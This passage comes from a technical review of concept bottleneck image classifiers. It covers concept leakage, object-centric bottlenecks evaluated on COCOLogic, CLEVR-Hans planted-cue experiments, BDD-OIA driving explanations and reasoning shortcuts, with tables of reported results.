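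Tapli and colleagues added a step that sets negative numbers to zero between two linear layers of the first stage, which prevents the stages from merging into one. Accuracy with random strings then fell about 25 points below accuracy with relevant concepts. They say the added step forces predictions to pass through the concepts. However, the model with relevant concepts scored about 85%, so the one with random strings must still have scored about 60%, compared with 1% for guessing. The added step makes the choice of words matter, but many correct answers still don't depend on meaningful words.

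The same study proposes a test that designers can run before training. It takes the 100 highest concept scores for each photograph, converts them to shares that add up to 1, and uses entropy to measure how evenly they are spread. The result can be expressed as the number of equally strong concepts that would give the same entropy. On ImageNet100, this number is about 39 for relevant concepts, 90 for Roman law and 96 for random strings. The gap is much smaller for birds, with 74 for the attributes people annotated and 89 for Roman law. The test can flag an absurd list, but it only measures whether a few concepts stand out and can't show that they describe the picture.

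SpLiCE sets weak and redundant words to zero, which makes it non-linear, so the merging argument doesn't apply to it directly. It is still worth testing, because the non-linear bottleneck also kept much of its accuracy with random strings.

### Checking concepts with a detector or with people

VLG-CBM (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) adds a check on whether a concept is visible. It uses Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts free text, to search each training photograph for the concepts on the list. The detector returns boxes with confidence scores, which become the training labels for the concept stage. A phrase such as "breeds in northern forests" is unlikely to get a box, so the check favours visible concepts. Tapli and colleagues object that it also excludes useful context and relations that boxes cannot capture.

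VLG-CBM's other safeguard is a limit on the number of effective concepts, meaning the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight per label. A classifier that can combine 2,500 random scores can rebuild the picture's hidden numbers, but five scores per label give it far less information. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) reports VLG-CBM's accuracy at a limit of five as 65.7% on CIFAR-100 and 75.8% on birds. Averaged over six limits from 5 to 30, the figures are 66.5% and 75.8%, so the shorter explanations reduce accuracy very little. Checking whether the five concept names are correct still requires labels from people.

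Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* and found that concepts learned from vision-language models can agree poorly with expert annotations even when the final labels are accurate. A follow-up, *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), shows how large the difference can be. The table gives F1 for the labels and AUC for the concepts, where an AUC of 0.5 is chance.

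| System | Faces: label F1 | Faces: concept AUC | Birds: label F1 | Birds: concept AUC | Skin: label F1 | Skin: concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| LF-CBM | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Concepts labelled by people | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 340 images labelled by people, plus CLIP | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

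The face task is to predict a celebrity's gender from 39 concepts such as hair colour and makeup. LF-CBM, whose first stage is trained to reproduce CLIP's similarity scores, predicts gender more accurately than any other model, although its concept scores are far less reliable than those learned from human annotations. On birds, its concept scores are worse than chance, yet it predicts the species almost as well as the model trained on hand-labelled concepts. LF-CBM's species accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the quality of its explanations, which are mostly wrong.

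VLG-CBM's detector seems to help on birds but not on faces or skin lesions. The bird result warrants some caution because all images of a species share the same attribute labels, so a model can score well on them just by recognising the species.

The last row of the table shows Debole and colleagues' remedy. People label the concepts in 340 images, 1.4% of the face training set. A statistical method called a Gaussian process then scores each new photograph according to the labelled images nearest to it in CLIP's space. This recovers much of the lost concept quality without requiring people to label every image.

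### Scoring each object separately

All these systems score a concept once for the whole photograph. A score for "dog" then doesn't show whether there are one or two dogs, and a small dog at the edge may not register at all. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* addresses this by scoring the words on each object as well. The system, OCB for short, has five steps:

1. An object finder proposes boxes, each with a certainty score. The researchers tried Mask R-CNN, a detector trained on COCO, and SAM (Segment Anything), which outlines things of any kind without naming them.
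2. A filter removes poor boxes. With Mask R-CNN, it drops boxes that cover less than 1% or more than 85% of the picture or have a certainty below 0.2. It also removes overlapping duplicates and keeps at most k boxes.
3. The system cuts out each box, resizes it and runs SpLiCE on the crop. It also runs SpLiCE on the whole photograph.
4. It combines all these word lists into one row of numbers.
5. A linear layer, the only part trained for the task, predicts the label from that row.

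The object finder passes on only boxes, without names, so even when Mask R-CNN has recognised a dog, SpLiCE has to name it again from the crop. In one example, the crops added a fork and a wine glass that were missing from the whole-image list. In another, they showed that the picture contained two pelicans. Crops of small objects sometimes produced noisy words.

The row from step 4 can take several forms. Suppose "dog" has a weight of 0.3 for the whole photograph, 0.5 and 0.4 for two crops that show dogs, and 0 for a third crop:

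| Way of combining | Entry for "dog" |
|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.5 |
| Sum | 1.2 |
| Count of non-zero weights | 3 |
| Sum and count | 1.2 and 3 |
| Side by side | 0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0 |

The count is 3 although there are two dogs, because it includes the whole photograph. Overlapping crops can raise it further. These counts are therefore harder to interpret than those in the protest classifier, which counted detected objects, each with its own mask.

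### What the objects add

The study compares OCB with the same classifier using only whole-image words. Because the crops give OCB more non-zero words, the study also includes an equal-capacity control, in which SpLiCE's penalty is lowered from 0.25 to 0.2 so that the whole-image lists have about as many words as OCB's.

The first three columns of the table show mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures that contain a given kind of object above pictures that don't. The last two show accuracy in per cent.

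| Model | PASCAL VOC | COCO, broad groups | COCO, detailed names | SUN397 | COCOLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 82.42 | 84.73 | 59.19 | 74.79 | 58.84 |
| Whole image, equal capacity | 82.90 | 86.31 | 61.70 | 74.85 | 60.01 |
| OCB with SAM | 84.37 | 86.91 | 63.33 | 75.13 | 62.42 |
| OCB with Mask R-CNN | 85.75 | 87.33 | 64.12 | 75.28 | 68.84 |

The control matters most for the broad groups in COCO, such as "animal" and "vehicle", where longer word lists alone account for 1.6 of the 2.6 points that OCB gains. On SUN397, a collection of scenes such as deserts and mountains, OCB is less than half a point ahead of the control, which makes sense because few of the scene labels depend on particular objects.

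The largest gain over the control is 8.8 points, on COCOLogic with boxes from Mask R-CNN. The task uses COCO photographs, and Mask R-CNN was trained on COCO to detect the same kinds of object that the task's rules mention. With boxes from SAM, which was not trained on COCO's categories, the gain is only 2.4 points. Anyone applying OCB to a new subject without a matching detector should expect a gain closer to SAM's.

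The 68.84 is also the highest score from 30 pairings of box limits and ways of combining the words. The lowest, 59.82, is just below the control, and the other 29 all beat it, so the direction of the result is sound even if 68.84 somewhat overstates its size.

Most of the gain comes from a single box. With one crop and summed words, accuracy on COCOLogic is already 67.77. One crop gives little information about how many objects there are or how they relate, so part of the benefit may come from showing the main object in more detail. A control with randomly placed boxes would help separate this effect from the benefit of information about object counts and relations, but the study doesn't include one.

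The decision always uses the whole-image words, so a label can depend on a word that SpLiCE derived from the background and that none of the boxes supports. The study doesn't measure accuracy with the crops alone.

The paper also has no end-to-end baseline, in either the main results or the appendix, so the table shows that objects improve this kind of concept bottleneck but not how much accuracy the bottleneck loses. The paper doesn't report a linear classifier on CLIP's unnamed numbers either, which would have taken little compute to train. It also doesn't test a plain object-level bottleneck with a second stage anyone could follow, in which a program applies COCOLogic's rules directly to the names of the objects that Mask R-CNN detects.

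Tapli and colleagues measured how much accuracy their whole-image bottlenecks lose compared with a baseline, a linear classifier on the same image features. With a ResNet, an older image network, the bottleneck scored 85.5% on ImageNet100 against the baseline's 91.3%, and 35.4% against 47.3% on a collection of 365 kinds of place. With the strongest image network they tried and a better vision-language model, the ImageNet100 scores were 96.1% and 96.6%. The bottlenecks were trained to imitate the baseline's outputs, and Tapli and colleagues warn that bottlenecks trained this way still need tests for leakage, so the small gap does not prove that the predictions rely on the concepts.

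### The ten rules of COCOLogic

Each label in COCOLogic stands for a logical rule about which objects are present in a photograph. The dataset includes only COCO photographs whose human annotations satisfy exactly one of these rules.

| Label | Rule | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied Interior | A couch or chair, and a person | 8,252 |
| Empty Seat | A couch or chair, and no person | 4,954 |
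| Leash vs Licence | A dog or a car, but not both | 4,188 |
| Odd Ride Out | Exactly one of bicycle, motorcycle, car, bus | 3,570 |
| Rural Animal Scene | A cow, horse or sheep, and no person | 2,965 |
| Personal Transport | A person, and a bicycle or a car but not both | 279 |
| Breakfast Guests | A bowl, and a dog, cat, horse, cow or sheep | 169 |
| Pair of Pets | Exactly two of cat, dog, bird | 56 |
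| Ambiguous Pairs | A cat or a dog but not both, and a bicycle or a motorcycle but not both | 36 |
| Animal Meets Traffic | A horse, cow or sheep, and a car, bus or traffic light | 24 |

The five largest labels cover 97.7% of the photographs. A classifier could reach 68.84% accuracy while misclassifying every photograph with one of the other five labels, which include the most intricate rule, Ambiguous Pairs. If the test set has the same mix, the rare labels can account for at most 2.3 points of OCB's gain, so most of it must come from questions such as whether someone is sitting on the chair. Balanced accuracy, which weights all labels equally, would have shown whether OCB also handles the rare rules, but the study reports only ordinary accuracy.

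### One or the other but not both

Several of the rules ask for one object or another but not both, which logicians call exclusive or. A linear layer that chooses between two labels can't express this. Let x be 1 if the picture contains a dog and 0 if not, and let y do the same for a car. The layer computes b + ux + vy and answers "yes" if the result is above zero. The rule sets four conditions:

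- Dog only: b + u > 0
- Car only: b + v > 0
- Neither: b ≤ 0
- Both: b + u + v ≤ 0

The first two conditions add up to 2b + u + v > 0, and the last two add up to 2b + u + v ≤ 0, so no choice of b, u and v satisfies all four. If a dog alone and a car alone each raise the score enough for a "yes", the two together raise it further, when they should lower it. Better boxes don't help, because this happens even when x and y are perfectly accurate. A decision tree can apply the rule by checking for a dog and then for a car, and a person can still follow it.

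The proof fails if "neither" and "both" have different labels. Let s be how many of the two objects are present, and let the scores for "neither", "one" and "both" be 0, s − 0.5 and 2s − 2. The correct label always has the highest score. When s = 1, the scores are 0, 0.5 and 0, so "one" is chosen.

COCOLogic has ten labels, and its filter also removes many of the awkward cases. A photograph with a car but no dog and no other vehicle was discarded because it satisfies both Leash vs Licence and Odd Ride Out. The photographs left under Leash vs Licence have either a dog and no car, or a car with another kind of vehicle and no dog. Photographs with both a dog and a car either have another label or were discarded. This filtering may be why a linear layer performs as well as it does. The study didn't try a tree or another non-linear second stage on the same words, so it is unknown how many of the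 remaining errors come from the linear layer.

### Why more boxes can hurt

The appendix gives accuracy on COCOLogic for different limits on the number of boxes from Mask R-CNN:

| Way of combining | 1 box | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 67.77 | 67.42 | 68.84 | 66.89 | 65.44 | 65.40 |
| Maximum | 64.31 | 66.72 | 68.67 | 66.97 | 65.33 | 65.23 |
| Side by side | 65.27 | 65.67 | 66.32 | 63.07 | 62.16 | 60.18 |
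| Count | 67.42 | 63.85 | 61.97 | 61.57 | 59.82 | 61.34 |

Sums, maximums and side-by-side lists all become less accurate beyond three boxes. The researchers suggest that extra boxes are often faulty or redundant, which is especially harmful when a rule depends on a count or on something being absent. For example, only a person distinguishes Occupied Interior from Empty Seat, so the label can flip if SpLiCE mistakes a coat over a chair for a person in one crop. If each crop had a 5% chance of such an error, the chance of at least one would be 14% with three boxes and 40% with ten. Counts lose the most accuracy, perhaps because a weak false detection of a person adds as much to a count as a clear, correct one.

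By contrast, more boxes help when the task is to name every object in a COCO photograph, so no single limit on the number of boxes suits both tasks. With summed words, mean average precision rises from 60.78 with one box to 63.82 with ten. An extra box often adds a real object that the list lacked, and a false word for one object does less damage to the scores for the others.

### Which object was black

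Adding up the words across crops also removes the information about which words describe the same object. If each crop gives its two words a weight of 1, a photograph of a black dog beside a white car has the same sum as one of a white dog beside a black car: black 1, white 1, dog 1, car 1. The second stage then can't learn a rule about black dogs, however many examples it gets. Maximums and counts have the same problem.

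The researchers warn that such combinations may also make it impossible to trace a concept back to its object when explaining a decision. This can be avoided for sums, because a linear layer multiplies the total for "black" by one weight, and the result equals the sum of the separate contributions from each crop. A program that stores each crop's word list can therefore calculate exactly how much each object added to the score. It can attribute "black" to the dog, even though the classifier would have treated a black car the same way.

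Placing the lists side by side keeps the objects separate but requires many weights. With 15,000 words scored on the whole image and on seven boxes, the row has 120,000 entries, so ten labels need 1.2 million weights, while COCOLogic has only 24,493 photographs. The boxes are ordered from most to least certain, so a dog may be in the first position in one picture and the third in the next, and the layer has to learn the weights for "dog" separately for each position. The layer also can't express "a black dog" as a combination, because it is linear and gives "black" and "dog" separate weights within each position. It would need an entry for the pair, such as the phrase "black dog" in the vocabulary.

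### Captions and smaller vocabularies

Cagliyan and colleagues replace the list of concepts with captions, which can link a colour to the dog. A frozen multimodal language model writes several descriptions of each photograph (five on most datasets), and a program removes the class names and broader category names. A text classifier then predicts the label from the descriptions alone. It reaches 81.1% on CIFAR-100, 76.9% on birds and 73.9% on ImageNet. The best bottlenecks of Tapli and colleagues reach 92.5%, 86.7% and 81.6%, though with different image networks. Nobody has published caption results on COCOLogic, where sentences might help most.

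Cagliyan and colleagues call their design leakage-free by construction because the text classifier never receives the pixels. This rules out information hidden in the decimals of a score, but removing the word "cardinal" does not prevent two other kinds of leakage. A language model that recognises a cardinal could include its red crest in the description even when a branch hides it, just as the species-wide attribute lists did. The text classifier could also learn the phrasing that the language model tends to use for certain kinds of picture.

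The text classifier is a large neural network, so people can read the captions but can't see how the classifier uses them to choose a label. The researchers directly test which phrases the classifier used by deleting a phrase and measuring how far the label's score falls. They also added a phrase typical of the correct class to the captions of often-misclassified photographs, which raised accuracy on birds from 41.7% to 55.5%. They used the correct label to choose the phrase and didn't check it against the photograph, so the test shows that the classifier responds to such phrases, not that the captions describe the birds correctly.

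*ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compares its bottleneck with an opaque classifier, which OCB does not do. The method starts with a large pool of unnamed patterns that a separate network has extracted from the numbers a frozen image model produces for each image. A small opaque network trained on the same numbers serves as the teacher. The method finds the photographs on which the bottleneck's output differs most from the teacher's, adds the pattern that best explains the difference, and repeats. Across six image collections, the bottleneck used 145 concepts on average and scored 0.4 points below the teacher.

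The method can also stop early on easy pictures. In one example, two concepts were enough for 90% confidence that a photograph showed a gorilla, while a polar bear needed 14 to reach 95%. A person can practically check a list that short, which matters because an automated system proposes a name for each pattern only after the method has selected it. Stammer and colleagues say that checking those names remains an open problem. They also point out that the method selects concepts for agreement with the teacher, so if the teacher relies on a shortcut, the bottleneck will reproduce it.

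## Synthetic shapes and driving scenes

It is hard to prove which visual cue a classifier uses in ordinary photographs, because nobody knows every cue that would work. Researchers can avoid this by generating the pictures themselves and planting a false cue. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting did this in *Right for the Right Concept* (2020) with CLEVR-Hans, a collection of computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. The name combines CLEVR, an earlier collection of such scenes, with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

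### A planted colour

The smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes. Each has 3,000 training images, 750 validation images and 750 test images.

| Class | True rule | Planted cue in training and validation images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is always grey |
| 2 | A small sphere and a small metal cube | The small sphere is always metal |
| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | None |

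In the test images, the large cube has a random colour and the small sphere can be metal or rubber. A classifier that has learned the true rules should do equally well on validation and test images, so a drop in accuracy suggests that it relied on the planted cues. A larger version, CLEVR-Hans7, has seven classes, four of them with planted cues. Some of its rules also depend on the position or number of objects.

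### One row for each object

The first stage of Stammer and colleagues' classifier is Slot Attention, a network that divides a picture among a fixed number of "slots", here ten. The slots compete for each part of the picture until, ideally, each covers a single object. The network then predicts the shape, size, colour, material and position of each slot's object. The researchers trained this stage beforehand on the original CLEVR scenes, with the correct attributes as labels.

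The first stage outputs a table with one row per object, so "large", "grey" and "cube" stay attached to the same object. The researchers rounded the scores for shape, size and colour to yes or no. The second stage is a Set Transformer, a neural network that gives the same answer whatever the order of the rows.

A person can read the table but can't follow the Set Transformer's calculation, so the researchers explained its decisions by applying integrated gradients to the table instead of the pixels, with a table of zeros as the baseline. For comparison, they trained a shortened ResNet34 end to end and explained its decisions with Grad-CAM heat maps.

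The table shows accuracy in per cent. The "corrected" models received extra feedback on their explanations during training.

| Model | CLEVR-Hans3, cue present | CLEVR-Hans3, cue removed | CLEVR-Hans7, cue present | CLEVR-Hans7, cue removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 99.6 | 70.3 | 96.1 | 84.5 |
| Object-by-object | 98.6 | 81.7 | 96.9 | 91.0 |
| End-to-end, corrected | 99.7 | 70.8 | 96.1 | 89.3 |
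| Object-by-object, corrected | 100.0 | 91.3 | 98.8 | 95.0 |

On CLEVR-Hans3, the named stage lowers accuracy by one point when the planted cues are present and raises it by 11 points when they are absent. Part of this gain probably comes from the attribute labels, which the end-to-end network never received. A fairer comparison would first train that network to predict the same attributes.

The object-by-object model used the planted cues even though its features were named. It lost 17 points when the cues were absent, and it recognised only 53% of the class 1 test images. It must have used the shapes as well as the colour, because CLEVR has eight colours and a model that required a grey cube would have recognised only about one in eight of those images.

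### Grey or cube

A heat map can mark the large cube in a class 1 image, but it looks the same whether the network responds to the cube's grey colour or its shape, because both occupy the same pixels.

Stammer and colleagues first demonstrate this with handwritten digits. Each digit had its own colour in the training images, and the colours changed in the test images. A simple end-to-end network reached 100% accuracy on the training images but 23% on the test images. When it mistook a zero for a nine, the heat map correctly highlighted the zero. The network made the mistake because the zero had the colour of the training nines, but only someone who knew the training images could have worked that out.

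The corrected end-to-end network is stronger evidence. The researchers gave it outlines of the relevant objects and trained it to produce heat maps that matched them. The maps then marked the right objects more clearly, but accuracy on the CLEVR-Hans3 test images rose by only half a percentage point. The network could still use a cube's colour even when its heat map marked the right cube. On CLEVR-Hans7, the same correction raised accuracy by almost five percentage points, so attention to the right objects helps with some rules.

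An explanation in terms of objects and attributes can separate the effect of shape from that of colour. Suppose a large cube adds 1 to the score for class 1 because it is a cube and 4 because it is grey. Integrated gradients would give "cube" an importance of 1 and "grey" an importance of 4, so a user would see that colour dominates. If the two contributions were swapped, the importances would change accordingly, but the heat map could stay the same.

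### Correcting the model through its explanations

Replacing a wrong concept score, as Koh and colleagues did for birds and knees, repairs one prediction. Stammer and colleagues instead used feedback on explanations to retrain the second stage. They added a penalty to the usual classification loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ × (1/N) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (aᵢⱼ − eᵢⱼ)²

Here N is the number of images, eᵢⱼ is the importance of table entry j in image i, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The user sets aᵢⱼ to 1 if that entry should matter and to 0 otherwise. To keep the total low, the model has to give the right label and base it on the right entries.

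With this feedback, test accuracy rose from 81.7% to 91.3% on CLEVR-Hans3 and from 91.0% to 95.0% on CLEVR-Hans7. When the second stage received the true attributes instead of Slot Attention's predictions, the corrected model was almost perfect, so most of the remaining errors came from wrongly predicted attributes. The explanations also moved 73% closer to the true rules on CLEVR-Hans3, but this is weaker evidence because the training rewarded this directly. The explanations improved least for rules that involve counting, which Stammer and colleagues attribute to the Set Transformer.

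No real users took part. A program supplied the complete true rule for the training images, which is more than most users would know. Anyone who could state the whole rule could write it as a short program that reads the object table, without training a second stage.

In a second experiment, the simulated user gave only one instruction, that the colour grey should never matter. Accuracy on class 1, the class with the grey cubes, rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Since the classes are the same size, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. A user who checked only class 1 would have missed this drop.

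### Driving scenes with annotated reasons

*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* notes that earlier models of this kind worked only on synthetic data. Researchers can't control the cues in real street scenes, but people can annotate the reasons for a decision. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, building the BDD-OIA dataset from 22,924 five-second driving clips. Each clip shows at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles.

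Paid online workers marked which of four actions were possible: moving forward, stopping or slowing down, turning or changing lane to the left, and turning or changing lane to the right. They also chose from 21 reasons, such as "traffic light is green" and "road is clear". Some reasons are far more common than others. "Traffic light is green" occurs 7,805 times and "no lane on the left" 150 times.

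Xu and colleagues' network starts with an object detector and selects the ten objects most likely to affect the driving decision. It combines unnamed features of those objects with unnamed features of the whole scene, then outputs actions and reasons in parallel. The predicted actions don't depend on the predicted reasons, so this is not a two-stage classifier.

Learning the reasons still helped the network predict actions, raising the overall F1 score from 0.675 when it learned actions alone to 0.734 when it gave actions and reasons equal weight. The gain was largest for going left, a rare action, where F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.63. Xu and colleagues present this as evidence that explainable systems can outperform uninterpretable ones. A more cautious reading is that the annotated reasons served as extra training labels, which are especially useful when examples are scarce.

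The reasons were unreliable, with an overall F1 score of 0.42, or 0.21 when each of the 21 reasons counted equally. They also depended little on the selected objects. The overall F1 score for reasons was 0.419 with scene features alone, 0.351 with object features alone, and 0.422 with the full network.

Xu and colleagues also report an action F1 of 0.601 for ResNet-101, an ordinary end-to-end network. This comparison is unfair because they shrank ResNet-101's input images from 1,280 × 720 pixels to 224 × 224, which would reduce a traffic light 10 pixels wide to about two.

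The annotations in BDD-OIA also have faults. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows a scene labeled with the reason "traffic light is green" although no traffic light is visible, and notes that the dataset has no boxes to show which object a reason refers to. *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (2024) removed duplicates and images without proper annotations, which left 7,946 training images, about half as many as Xu and colleagues had used.

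### A "red light" that is really a pedestrian

Suppose designers build a true two-stage classifier for the driving task. The second stage is a fixed rule: stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and otherwise go. The first stage has to recognise red lights and pedestrians, but it learns only from the correct actions because labelling the concepts takes a lot of work. The table shows the outputs of three possible first stages.

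| In the scene | Correct model | Swapped model | Merged model | Action in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Go |
| Red light only | Red light | Pedestrian | Red light | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | Pedestrian | Red light | Red light | Stop |
| Both | Both | Both | Red light | Stop |

All three models choose the right action every time, so we can't tell from accuracy which one is correct. But when the swapped or merged model stops for a pedestrian, its explanation gives a red light as the reason.

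Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call this a reasoning shortcut. By their definition, a model has taken one if it fits the training labels as well as any model could, but its concepts don't match the true ones. They also give a way to count shortcuts. Let g be the true situation, α(g) the concepts that the first stage reports and β the rule. The number of first stages that fit the labels perfectly is the number of mappings α for which

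β(α(g)) = β(g) for every situation g in the training data.

In the driving example, a scene with neither object must map to "nothing". The other three situations can each map to any of the three reports that make the car stop. That gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts.

The confusion becomes dangerous when the rule changes. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin et al., 2025) describes a vehicle that may ignore red lights in an emergency if there are no pedestrians on the street. When someone is crossing, the merged model reports a red light and no pedestrian, so the vehicle drives on. A user's correction can have the same result, because deleting the false "red light" from that scene leaves the merged model with no concept that requires a stop.

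More training images don't necessarily help. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained models to add two handwritten digits, with every possible pair in the training data. Among models that fitted the sums almost perfectly, between 83% and 100% learned a shortcut, depending on the method. None did when the same digit reader processed each image separately. Two threes sum to 6, so a reader that gives both the same label must label them 3.

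This protection depends on which pairs are in the training data. In a harder version with only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, one method predicted the sums with an F1 score of 0.99 but the digits with an F1 score of 0.002, even though it processed each digit separately.

### How shortcuts differ from leakage

In the leakage example with two bird species, "yellow wing" was true of both, and the decimals of the score carried the extra information. A reasoning shortcut can occur without such decimals. The swapped driving model, for example, can give plain yes-or-no answers, which rounding would not change.

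A test for leakage can miss a shortcut. If red lights and pedestrians are equally common, each concept in the swapped model carries the same amount of information about the action as the true concept with the same name, so a measure of task leakage would be zero. The measure would detect the merged model, because its "red light" determines the action by itself. Leakage and shortcuts can therefore overlap, but they often arise for different reasons. Leakage can make up for a concept missing from the list, whereas shortcuts can occur even when the listed concepts fully determine the label.

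CLEVR-Hans shows a third kind of fault. The first stage usually identified the colour and shape correctly, but the second stage relied on the wrong one. Because the concepts were named correctly, the mistake was visible in the explanation, which is not the case with a reasoning shortcut, where the concepts are misnamed.

### Shortcuts in real driving scenes

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tested for shortcuts on BDD-OIA with DeepProbLog, a method that applies logical rules to probabilities. If the first stage assigns a probability of 0.6 to a red light and 0.5 to a pedestrian, the probability of stopping is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Training can then adjust the concept probabilities to improve the predicted action. The researchers treated the 21 annotated reasons as the true concepts.

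| Training | F1, actions | F1, concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 0.714 | 0.394 |
| Action labels, with a penalty for using few concepts | 0.721 | 0.481 |
| Action and concept labels | 0.682 | 0.605 |
| First stage trained on concept labels, then frozen | 0.648 | 0.603 |
| Concept labels, plus unnamed features | 0.708 | 0.621 |

The models trained without concept labels predict actions best and concepts worst. For some actions, they output the same set of concepts whatever the scene contains. Concept labels raise the F1 score for concepts by 0.21 and lower the score for actions by 0.03. Training the first stage separately and freezing it lowers the action score by twice as much. The model in the last row, a concept bottleneck by other researchers, avoids most of this loss, but its decisions also use unnamed features.

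Even with concept labels, the concepts are far from reliable, partly because of errors in the annotations. In many scenes where a left turn was possible, the annotators had marked as absent the concepts needed to justify it.

### What concept labels and detectors rule out

In the red-light example, labeling one concept removes most of the shortcuts. Suppose every training image is labeled for whether it contains a pedestrian. The model must then map a scene with only a red light to "red light", because the car has to stop and the model can't report a pedestrian. In the two situations with a pedestrian, the model can still report a red light or not. This leaves 2 × 2 = 4 possible mappings instead of 27. Labeling red lights as well leaves only the correct mapping.

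Complete labels are rarely practical to collect, but a few might be enough. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) argues that one labelled image per concept can resolve the ambiguity if the model has to match new images to these examples. It uses handwritten digits, which vary much less than pedestrians.

Another way to avoid this problem is to train the detector separately. If it learns from images in which people have labelled pedestrians and traffic lights, and is then frozen, the action labels can't change what its names mean. The frozen segmenters in the protest classifier are protected in the same way, although they can still misname objects.

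A system that separates the objects but doesn't learn their names from labels lacks this protection. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on CLEVR scenes with two to four objects. The models processed each object separately but received no concept labels. Their F1 score was 0.99 for the class but only 0.19 to 0.25 for the concepts.

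Two of these models also had to learn the second stage, which makes the problem worse. When Bortolotti and colleagues gave the learned second stages the true concepts, the F1 score for the class was 0.01. Each second stage worked only with the concept encoding its own first stage had learned, so a user who corrected every concept would have ruined the prediction.

Both stages can be wrong in ways that cancel out, which Bortolotti and colleagues call a joint reasoning shortcut. They give the example of a model that predicts whether the sum of two digits is odd. With digits from 0 to 4, there are 64 shortcuts if the rule is fixed and about 100,000 if the model has to learn it.

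Concept labels don't solve this second problem. In one test, the training data included no pairs with an even digit first and an odd digit second. Without concept labels, the F1 score on such pairs was 0.01. Labels for every digit raised it to 0.40. The score reached 0.97 only when the researchers also trained the second stage directly on true digits and their correct answers. If two concepts always occur together in training, the second stage can't learn from correct labels alone which one matters, just as in the scenes with grey cubes.

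### Known rules on real photographs

The same ambiguity can arise with real photographs. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) describes a task in which small photographs of animals and vehicles are classified using seven concepts, including "metallic", "wing" and "hairy". An object that is metallic, has wings and is not an animal counts as an aeroplane, whether or not it is hairy. A model can therefore predict "hairy" for every aeroplane and still label it correctly.

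In *COCOLogic-V2*, Steinmann, Wüst and colleagues (2026) tested known rules on 28,500 everyday photographs from COCO. They replaced the first COCOLogic collection partly because it allowed shortcuts. For example, a bowl alone was enough to identify "Breakfast Guests", whose rule also requires an animal. The new version has ten rules, and a photograph can satisfy several of them. It also includes near misses, which fail a rule by a single detail. "Double Serving" requires exactly two of bottle, cup and pizza, so a photograph with all three is a near miss.

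The table shows results in per cent. A coin flip would get 50% of the near misses right.

| First stage | Second stage | Balanced accuracy | Near misses correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| True object labels | Weighted sum | 94.0 | 44.1 |
| True object labels | Small neural network | 99.6 | 94.3 |
| Mask R-CNN detector | Weighted sum | 88.8 | 42.0 |
| Mask R-CNN detector | Small neural network | 92.1 | 48.5 |
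| OCB | Weighted sum | 85.8 | 31.2 |
| CLIP concept scores | Weighted sum | 84.7 | 28.1 |
| None (end-to-end ResNet-50) | None | 86.8 | 40.5 |

The plain object-level bottleneck beats the end-to-end network by 2 points with a weighted sum and by 5 with a small neural network. As in the first COCOLogic test, Mask R-CNN had the advantage of already having learned COCO's object names. OCB, which names its objects with CLIP, does slightly worse than the end-to-end network, so reliable names seem to matter more here than separate crops.

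Most models fail on near misses despite high overall accuracy, because they predict "yes" when the relevant objects are present, whether or not the exact condition is met. Even with perfect object labels, a weighted sum gets only 44% of the near misses right, because it can't express rules such as "one or the other but not both". A small neural network can, and reaches 94%. With Mask R-CNN's labels, the same kind of network falls to 48.5%, so detection errors account for most of the remaining errors.

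Near misses don't catch every false cue. Steinmann and colleagues give the example of "Surf Trip", which requires as many people as surfboards and at least one of each. A model could use the presence of water instead.

Another experiment tested whether systems could work out a rule from 24 photographs. One method searches for a short program that refers to named objects, which a person can read and check. Its balanced accuracy was 89.2% with true object labels and 72.3% when a vision-language model had to identify the objects. Claude Opus 4.7, which received the example photographs directly, scored 75.5%. It stated one rule exactly, but for "Double Serving" it described a related pattern without the exact count. The program labels photographs by applying its rule, whereas a language model can state the right rule and still label photographs in some other way, so its stated rule needs a separate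 test.

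## Scene recognition and tests with human users

Unlike the COCOLogic labels, scene labels such as "kitchen" or "beach" do not follow exact rules about objects, though a sink or sand is often a strong clue. *Object Bank* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2010) described a classifier that recognised scenes from the responses of many object detectors. Later researchers measured how much of an end-to-end scene classifier's behaviour could be reproduced using labelled objects. They also tested whether explanations help people judge a classifier's output.

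### A bank of object detectors

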